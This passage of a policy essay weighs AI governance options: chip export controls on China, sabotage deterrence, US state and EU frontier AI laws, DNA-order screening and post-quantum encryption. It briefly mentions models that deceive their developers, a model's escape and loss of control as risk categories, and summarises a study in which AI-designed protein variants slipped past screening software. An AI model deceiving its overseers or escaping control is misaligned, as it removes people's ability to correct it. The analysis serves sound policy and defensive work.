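Renting was a bigger gap in the controls. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent them in nearby countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. A new rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips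 provide (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 such chips would need about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the training threshold in the federal law that Anthropic proposed. The limit therefore allows a company to run models and train small ones, but not to train a frontier model quickly. Because the limit applies to each data centre or linked group of centres, a company could use more chips by renting from several unconnected centres, but it would struggle to use them all for a single large training run.

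Three bills would go further. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict chip sales and give Congress a say over them, and the Chip Security Act would require ways to detect smuggled chips. The MATCH Act would ban the sale and servicing of critical chipmaking tools to advanced Chinese factories (CNAS (2026)). It would also push allies to adopt the same limits. FAI's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* explains that buyers can use front companies to evade current controls on named companies, and that countrywide rules would prevent this. On 30 November Amodei was still asking Congress to pass all three bills.

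### How far behind China is

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. They can train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that others have already shown to work, and buy similar training data more cheaply. By this estimate, these advantages roughly halve the gap, so chip controls are only one of the things that determine its size.

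The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described the company as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, however, K3 scored 44 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

Nobody knows how much further ahead the United States would be if it had enforced the controls fully. CSIS cites estimates that over a million Nvidia chips reached China through grey markets after October 2022, and that Huawei got more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. The Nvidia figure covers chips that the company had made less powerful. Nvidia sold many such chips to China legally, so the figure is weak evidence of how many of its best chips were smuggled.

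The rental market was probably much larger than direct sales in 2026. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed sales to China would total less than $10 billion a year at their latest quarterly rate.

The Hindustan Times column *The Jensen Huang Panic* cites a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and on copying American models were noticeably slowing Chinese progress within weeks. That may be true of companies that lost access to rented chips, but it is too early to see the effect in finished models.

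### The claim that a lead buys caution

Amodei's November essay calls for Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to end remote access from China to data centres. He argues that this would help the United States keep its lead and give companies room to develop their models more carefully (InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026)). He had written in September that if democratic countries slowed down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

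In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader's safety can equal its lead divided by enmity. In that case, controls that widen the lead also raise safety, but only if enmity grows by a smaller proportion than the lead. If controls widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

ChinaTalk argues for caution on the grounds that slowing down would shorten the American lead less than many people think. If American companies delayed public release of new models by six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI to automate research, would shorten the lead but probably not eliminate it. If this is right, the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for an agreement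 with China.

Delaying public release gives defenders and evaluators more time, but a company can keep building stronger models internally. Limits on computing power or automated research would slow the dangerous work itself and, unlike a release delay, would use up some of the lead.

### Whether leaders spend their lead on safety

A single American company cannot use the country's lead over China to slow down, because its domestic rivals are much closer behind than China is. Even if export controls doubled that lead, a company that slowed down alone would lose just as much ground to its domestic rivals. To use the lead this way, Congress or the president would have to slow all the American companies together.

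The US government has shown little interest in building a lead over China and then using it for safety. Trump has instead cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. Politicians also have an economic reason to avoid slowing AI development. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American economic output in 2027.

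Companies gave up some of their leads over one another through the delays of 2026. But METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up suggests that the overall pace rose despite these delays.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks that Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research is hopelessly short. He assumes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and extremely dangerous AI. Six such waits would add 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants Congress to require, would add 12 to 18 months, longer than most estimates of the American lead over China. The actual delay would be shorter because companies could keep using older models for research during each wait. Even so, a law that caused the one- to two-year delay Amodei hopes for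 might eliminate the American lead unless it also slowed China.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead would seem large enough for the United States to slow down. People in Washington told her that the country needed tighter controls to feel comfortable slowing down, but none could tell her how far ahead would be enough. Benchmarks have shown China behind for the past year, yet many Americans still describe it as catching up or even winning, often citing advantages that matter little for frontier models. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulation.

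Congress could answer her objection by deciding in advance how to use the lead. For example, it could require longer waits between generations of models whenever government testers found China more than nine months behind. Without such a rule, a longer lead only makes it easier for American developers to be cautious, and they may prefer to use it to move further ahead.

The controls may even speed up American developers. Nvidia told investors that the new rule would not reduce its total revenue, because other customers were waiting for its chips. Many of the chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent will therefore go to other customers, including American developers.

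### Self-sufficiency and hostility

Controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Chinese companies that cannot rely on Nvidia have to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which gives those suppliers money and their engineers experience. In August, James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Nvidia had returned too late because Chinese chips had already taken over the market. According to the Hindustan Times column, letting Chinese developers rent American chips abroad had drawn business away from Chinese chipmakers. If so, the new rule helps those chipmakers.

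Chinese output was still small when the controls were relaxed. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best AI chip in 2026. Even if Huawei met that target, its output would only match the number of H200s that were stuck in Hong Kong.

The H200 episode suggests that relaxing the controls now would not end China's drive for self-sufficiency. Beijing turned down hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies wanted to buy. It had also begun subsidising its chip industry years before the 2022 controls, which probably accelerated an existing policy.

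Which effect matters more depends on when the most dangerous period in AI comes. Controls reduce the supply of chips immediately, but a country needs many years to build an advanced chip industry. If the dangerous period comes within two or three years, China will probably have less computing power during it than it would have had without the controls. If it comes in ten or fifteen years, the controls may by then have helped create a rival supplier that the US government cannot restrict.

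Chinese hostility to such controls is hard to measure. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes a Chinese expert who called Amodei's September proposals "hostile" and "groundless". After the remote-access rule, China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures. Such statements are partly meant for domestic audiences. But if Chinese leaders come to see AI safety as an excuse for holding their country back, they will be less willing to believe American warnings about a real danger.

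### Controls as a bargaining chip

Some supporters reply that controls make an agreement more likely because they give the United States something to trade. It could offer to relax them if China accepted inspections and limits on dangerous AI work.

The United States can bargain with export controls only if it is willing to give them up. Amodei wants it to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which rules out lifting them in exchange for safety commitments. A government that values its lead for military reasons would also hesitate to give it up in exchange for a promise of caution. When Trump relaxed the policy on the H200, he attached conditions on testing, quantities and tariffs, but none required Chinese developers to make their AI safer.

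The controls also become less useful in negotiations over time. Beijing's refusal of the H200s suggests that it would now give up little for older chips. It might offer more for Nvidia's newest chips, or for chipmaking tools, until Chinese companies can make adequate substitutes.

The two governments have started to talk about AI while the controls remain in force. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In November the United States put its remote-access rule into effect on the day the two presidents were due to meet again in Shenzhen.

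Export controls do not prevent talks, but they may make it harder to agree on limits to AI training. A channel for reporting incidents requires little of either side, while limits on training would require each government to let the other check its data centres. China may be reluctant to reveal how many chips it has, and where it got them, to a country that is trying to cut off its supply.

### Deterrence by sabotage

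A longer American lead could also frighten China into trying to destroy that lead. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Amodei writes that he mainly fears authoritarian governments will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority. Chinese leaders could fear that the United States will do the same. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

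*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could use it to gain decisive power. The state would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Since each side could do this to the other, neither could safely make a bid for dominance. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argued that it could keep the peace if both governments understood it.

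Critics point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually and much of the progress comes from software that outsiders can't see. A government might therefore strike a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late. Sabotage may also fail, because a developer can keep copies of its models and spread its work over many sites. A threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country may not be believable, or may start the war it was meant to prevent.

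A lead in AI could raise the risk of war even if the threat of sabotage does not reliably deter anyone. Suppose Chinese leaders thought that retaliation for sabotage would do their country 30% as much harm as permanent inferiority. They would gain from sabotage if it cut the chance of permanent inferiority by more than 30 percentage points. A small American lead would rarely make permanent inferiority that likely, but a large one might, particularly if American companies were using it to automate their research. China would have less reason to attack if the United States slowed down in a way that China could verify, and more if it raced ahead in secret.

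### Four-risk account

The tables compare American export controls with no controls. "Rivals follow" means China holds back its most dangerous AI work, perhaps in return for relaxed controls later. If rivals do not follow, China develops AI as fast as its chips allow.

In the first case, the United States makes its developers use the longer lead for safety work.

| Risk | If rivals follow | If rivals do not follow |
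|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Falls, because leading developers in both countries take more time over safety | Probably falls, provided that the slowdown does not use up the whole lead |
| Misuse | Falls slightly, because developers have longer to improve safeguards | Probably falls slightly, because strong Chinese open-weight models arrive later |
| Concentration of power | Probably rises slightly, because the United States and its companies hold more of the world's computing power | Probably rises slightly, for the same reason |
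| War between states | Probably falls, because each side can see the other holding back | Not settled: China has less reason to fear a sudden American breakthrough, but may resent the controls |

In the second case, American developers use the longer lead to move further ahead.

| Risk | If rivals follow | If rivals do not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Not settled: China's developers take fewer risks, but American ones may build dangerous systems sooner | Probably rises, because American developers get more chips and still do not slow down |
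| Misuse | Changes little, because stronger American models offset the delay to Chinese ones | Changes little, for the same reason |
| Concentration of power | Rises, because a few American companies and their government move further ahead of everyone else | Rises, though less if China builds its own chip industry |
| War between states | Not settled: China's restraint lowers tension, but it may not last if the United States races ahead | Probably rises, because China may see sabotage as its last chance to avoid permanent inferiority |

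## AI safety laws passed by one state or bloc

A country that wants its AI companies to use a lead over foreign rivals to work on safety has to hold all of them to the same rule, which usually takes a law. A company that obeys then doesn't fall behind the others the law covers. In Gan's model of three companies, a common rule lowered the risk far more than one company's restraint did. But companies that obey can still lose ground to competitors in countries the law doesn't cover.

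### How a law spreads through market access

A legislature can regulate companies based elsewhere if they want to sell in its territory. California bans the sale of pork from farms that keep breeding pigs in very small pens, wherever the farms are, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected the pork industry's challenge to the law. A company that accepts such a rule may follow it everywhere, because making two versions of a product costs more than making one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, after the European Union's influence on products sold worldwide.

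The effect is strongest when a company can't vary the regulated activity by location. A developer can easily offer a feature in Texas and withhold it in France. But it trains each model only once, so a rule about training changes the model that everyone gets.

If a law reaches a developer only through sales in one jurisdiction, the profit from those sales limits how strict the law can be. Suppose a developer earns 15% of its worldwide profit there. It will accept an audit that costs 0.1% of that worldwide profit, or a training delay that costs 10%. If the delay costs 20%, the developer would earn more by leaving. But if a second jurisdiction, worth another 10% of its profit, requires the same delay, leaving both would cost 25%, so the developer complies.

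A company that publishes open weights can reach users in a jurisdiction without having paying customers or offices there, so it has little to lose by ignoring the law.

### What the laws require

California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed close copies, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the three laws. The European Union's AI Act is older and broader, and it includes a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

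| Law | Whom it mainly covers | Main duties | When it binds | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
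| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same developers | Similar to New York's, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | The same as New York's |
| EU AI Act | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Document the model; above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

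The maximum European fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. The European Commission can also restrict or recall a model, whereas the state laws rely mainly on fines.

California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Levi and colleagues put New York's threshold at 100 people. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which cites the amended New York law, calls the three states' definitions virtually identical.

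California adopted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 lets some of them earn an official credential. Neither law requires developers to get an audit, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. However, an audit can reduce a company's liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Nine days after the laws were adopted, Governor Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch".

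Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois' audit as a move from disclosure to verification. But each developer writes its own framework and chooses the thresholds and safeguards in it. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and followed that framework, so a company with a poor framework could pass.

These duties take money and staff time but hardly slow development. A limit on how soon a company may train or use its next model would slow development much more, and no American state has passed one.

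### Whether companies changed what they do elsewhere

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws have created a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states and across the country. This is plausible for published documents, which anyone can read online. But a developer can also easily write two versions of a document. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he takes this as a sign that companies will submit one plan to the state and follow another.

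Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 passed, so companies' published frameworks are weak evidence of the laws' influence. SB 53 mainly made it harder for companies to abandon or ignore their frameworks.

Incident reports cannot yet show whether California's law reduces catastrophic risk, because companies file them confidentially and the state will not publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. The law also defines critical incidents mostly as those involving death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Some of the break-ins that companies disclosed last summer may not have met that definition, and if so, the law did not require companies to report them.

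The European Union offers a better test of how companies respond to rules they dislike. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies were still bound by the Act, so the dispute was over how to comply, not whether to sell in Europe.

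Meta refused to license several Llama models that process images to companies based in the EU, and Apple launched its AI features there months late. Both cases show that a company will split its product by region when that is cheap. They don't show that safety duties drive products away, because Meta's complaint was mainly about the use of personal data and Apple's about competition law. Keeping a model out of Europe also doesn't make it safer for people elsewhere.

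### The objections from industry

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned in December that conflicting rules could lead some services to withdraw from certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Frontier developers have shown little sign of doing so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still based in California and sell there. This is weak evidence of how they would respond to stricter laws, though, because California's SB 53 requires so little of them.

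Schruers also said that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. That is a fair criticism of many state AI laws, but the frontier laws place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Among those companies, the smallest would bear the largest relative burden. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of the revenue of a company just over the threshold and 0.025% of the revenue of one earning $20 billion. When Anthropic proposed federal rules in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of wanting to lock in its own dominance. A cost of 1% of revenue is unlikely to keep a competitor out, but a long compulsory delay might, if the competitor had to keep paying for staff and chips while it waited.

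The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, opposed California's audit laws because they could fragment standards that are still developing. OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. State laws may therefore help produce a national one, since a company that already has to follow three states' laws has more reason to want a single rule, though it also has a reason to make that rule weak.

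### The federal move to override state laws

Congress had not overridden the state laws by early December 2026. It had come close with a ten-year moratorium that would have put nothing in their place, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports.

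A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but pressure has still stopped or weakened state AI laws. A Utah frontier AI bill similar to California's passed a House committee without dissent. It died after the White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

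A federal bargain is the more serious threat to state laws. In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. In return, independent auditors would inspect the largest developers every six months, and each violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). In July they followed with the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, incident reporting and audits. The first two are central to all three state laws, while only Illinois requires audits.

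Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objected to a freeze on state AI laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A weak law blocks stronger ones when it bars states from passing them. Newsom vetoed a broader safety bill in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later, but SB 53 did not stop Illinois from adding compulsory audits. A weak federal law that barred states from going further would have prevented those audits.

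Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since begun rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and that she may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so a strong law still needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

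### Amodei's five elements

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements, several of which Anthropic already follows in some form. InfoCom and The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) summarise the five elements.

| Element | What it would require | Likely effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the dangers of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it | Small |
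| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the most advanced models | Small, unless a model fails |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the companies with access similar to employees' | Small |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones | Large if it applies to every generation |
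| Pacing the frontier | The government can block training or use when a model's abilities pass set limits and its safeguards have not kept up | Large whenever safety work falls behind |

Amodei wants this law to set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

Anthropic had circulated a much weaker draft in October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, by asking a federal judge in Washington. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked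 AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates protested that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of the November proposals but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for them. In comments reported by Common Dreams, he suggests testing this by writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

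### The case for a ban instead

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that goes further. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

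Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to judging models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies could carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to the testing and pacing elements, which depend on good tests. It has less force against a fixed wait, because a regulator only has to check that enough time has passed.

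A permanent ban on superintelligence has a similar weakness, because officials would have to recognise such a system before a company finished building it. The temporary pause avoids this problem by covering all advanced development, but would use up far more of the American lead. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz notes that this is an objection to America pausing alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

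### Four-risk account

The tables cover laws that bind every frontier developer in one country or bloc. "Rivals follow" means that every other country with frontier developers, including China, passes and enforces a similar law.

For disclosure and audit duties:

| Risk | If rivals follow | If rivals do not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Probably falls slightly, because outsiders can find unsafe practices at every leading developer | Probably falls slightly, because many leading developers want access to the market |
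| Misuse | Probably falls slightly, because companies have to explain and maintain their safeguards | Changes little, because attackers can use models from developers outside the law's reach |
| Concentration of power | Probably falls slightly, because companies find it harder to hide what they are building | Probably falls slightly within the jurisdiction, for the same reason |
| War between states | Changes little, although governments may find it easier to judge each other's progress | Changes little, because the duties cost almost no speed |

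For limits on development, such as compulsory waits:

| Risk | If rivals follow | If rivals do not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Falls, because safety research has more time to catch up with each generation of models | Probably falls if the delay is shorter than the country's lead; not settled if it is longer |
| Misuse | Falls slightly, because new dangerous abilities arrive later and with better safeguards | Probably falls slightly, until foreign developers offer similar models |
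| Concentration of power | Not settled: no company can pull ahead as suddenly, but governments gain power over who may build AI | Not settled, for the same reason; rises if an authoritarian state takes a lasting lead |
| War between states | Probably falls, because each government has less reason to fear a sudden breakthrough | Changes little while the country keeps its lead; not settled if a rival overtakes it |

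## Defences that work whoever builds the AI

A safety law has no effect on developers outside its jurisdiction, or on copies of an open-weight model that attackers already hold. Some measures avoid this problem because they protect what an attacker would target or control what an attacker needs. For example, someone planning to release an engineered virus needs physical materials, which a supplier can refuse to sell no matter which model gave the advice. DNA suppliers, software makers and governments can build such defences without persuading any AI company to slow down.

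### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Laboratories rarely make long stretches of DNA themselves. They send the sequence they want to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Nearly all of these orders are for medicine, farming or basic research, but a supplier could unknowingly make the gene for a toxin or part of a dangerous virus. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step a "key choke point", because it is where a digital design becomes a physical object.

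A DNA supplier that screens its orders confirms who the customer is and whether they work somewhere with a legitimate use for the DNA. It also uses software to compare the ordered sequence with the genes of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a close match, a specialist reviews the order and may ask the customer to explain it. The supplier then fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities. A match does not prove bad intent, since vaccine researchers also need genes from dangerous viruses.

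Many gene synthesis companies voluntarily screen their customers and the sequences they order. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, requires its members to do so and has estimated that they have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity.

Governments have mostly encouraged screening without requiring it. In 2024 the Biden administration published rules that would require federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory. So at the start of 2026, the United States, Britain and the EU still had no general legal duty to screen.

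Suppliers that do not screen orders matter more than their market share suggests, because attackers can choose where to buy. Suppose suppliers with 80% of the market screen, and each catches 90% of dangerous orders. If attackers chose suppliers at random, screening would stop 72% of dangerous orders. If half of the attackers knew which suppliers did not screen and bought from them, it would stop only 36%. Getting the last 20% of the market to screen would raise that figure to 90%, so in this example the last 20% adds more protection than the first 80%.

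DNA suppliers also face a collective-action problem. A supplier that screens orders has to pay for software and specialists and sometimes loses a sale, while one that doesn't screen can charge less. Governments can solve this problem more easily than they can slow down AI. A government can forbid its laboratories to buy from any supplier that doesn't screen, wherever the supplier is based, much as California bans the sale of pork that doesn't meet its animal-welfare rules, even if it comes from another state. But it can't stop an attacker in another country from buying from a supplier that doesn't screen.

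### A test of the screening software

Screening software looks for similarities to known threats, so it may miss a new harmful protein. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested how serious this weakness was in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used open-source AI to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*.

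The systems missed thousands of the variants, according to Microsoft's account of the study. The researchers then worked with the software's makers on a fix, which suppliers began using before the study appeared in *Science*. In a second trial, the fixed systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports.

The 97% covers only the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to work like the original proteins. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been harmful. The study gives much better evidence of a gap in the old software than of how safe the new software is.

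The screening tools will also need repeated repairs. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert describes predicting which future synthetic proteins could be dangerous as a significant challenge. IDT, an American DNA supplier, lists continuous testing of screening tools among the study's recommendations and quotes the study's call for governments to fund such work. Customer checks help because a supplier that cannot tell what a gene does can still ask why someone with no laboratory wants it.

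### How much AI adds to the threat

The value of screening depends partly on how many more people could make a biological weapon with AI's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that frontier models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. These tests do not show whether a beginner can carry out a model's advice in a laboratory.

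The study therefore put 153 novices in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either AI models or only the internet on five tasks that together resemble part of the work of building a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

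AI may still have helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely.

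So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The models are also more than a year old, and later ones may be more helpful. The participants were novices, who may gain less than people with some training who can tell good advice from bad. The trial is good evidence that models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into capable virologists within a few weeks, but weak evidence of how much a stronger model would help a trained biologist.

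Screening reduces the risk despite this uncertainty, though the size of the benefit varies. If the chance of a catastrophic biological attack without AI is 1%, and screening stops 36% of attempts, as in the example with well-informed attackers, then screening lowers the risk by 0.36 percentage points. If AI multiplied that 1% chance by 0.74, the benefit would be 0.27 points, and if it multiplied it by 2.62, 0.94 points. The trial's range describes a single task, not a whole attack, so the real uncertainty is probably wider. A government can still require screening without first settling how dangerous AI is.

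### The move to post-quantum encryption

Encryption can also protect people from attackers, whichever AI model the attackers use. Banks, hospitals and websites rely on methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which depend on mathematical problems that are thought to take ordinary computers too long to solve. A large quantum computer could solve them, but nobody has built one yet. Post-quantum cryptography uses other problems, many involving lattices (grids of points in many dimensions), that should be too hard for quantum computers as well.

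On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement on AI and cryptography that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems now in use. The agencies said these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). They did not name the systems. They expect criminals and hostile states to gain similar AI abilities and want industry and government to upgrade first, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

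Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's call for post-quantum encryption the day it was made, according to Anews' *Major US tech firms back government push for post-quantum encryption* (2026). The next day NIST (2026), which sets American civilian standards for cryptography, urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch. NIST had approved its previous transition plan, Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026), six weeks earlier.

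Many people confused the private disclosures with research that Anthropic had published on 30 November, in which an unreleased Claude model found a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers concluded that, at the sizes in use, the attack would need far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are also impractical (MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*). NIST remains confident in the standards, although Anthropic wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

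There are still only rumours about what the companies disclosed privately. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) relays a claim by the security expert Bruce Schneier that a reliable source told him of a break in P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories.

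There is good reason to switch to new encryption quickly whether or not the rumour is true. Spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once someone finds a way to break the encryption, and the NSA believes that adversaries are already collecting them. Suppose a hospital sends a record in 2034 that has to stay secret for 20 years. If it still uses the old encryption, the record is safe only if nobody breaks that encryption before 2054. Switching in 2030 would protect everything the hospital sends from then on, but not the copies that spies already have.

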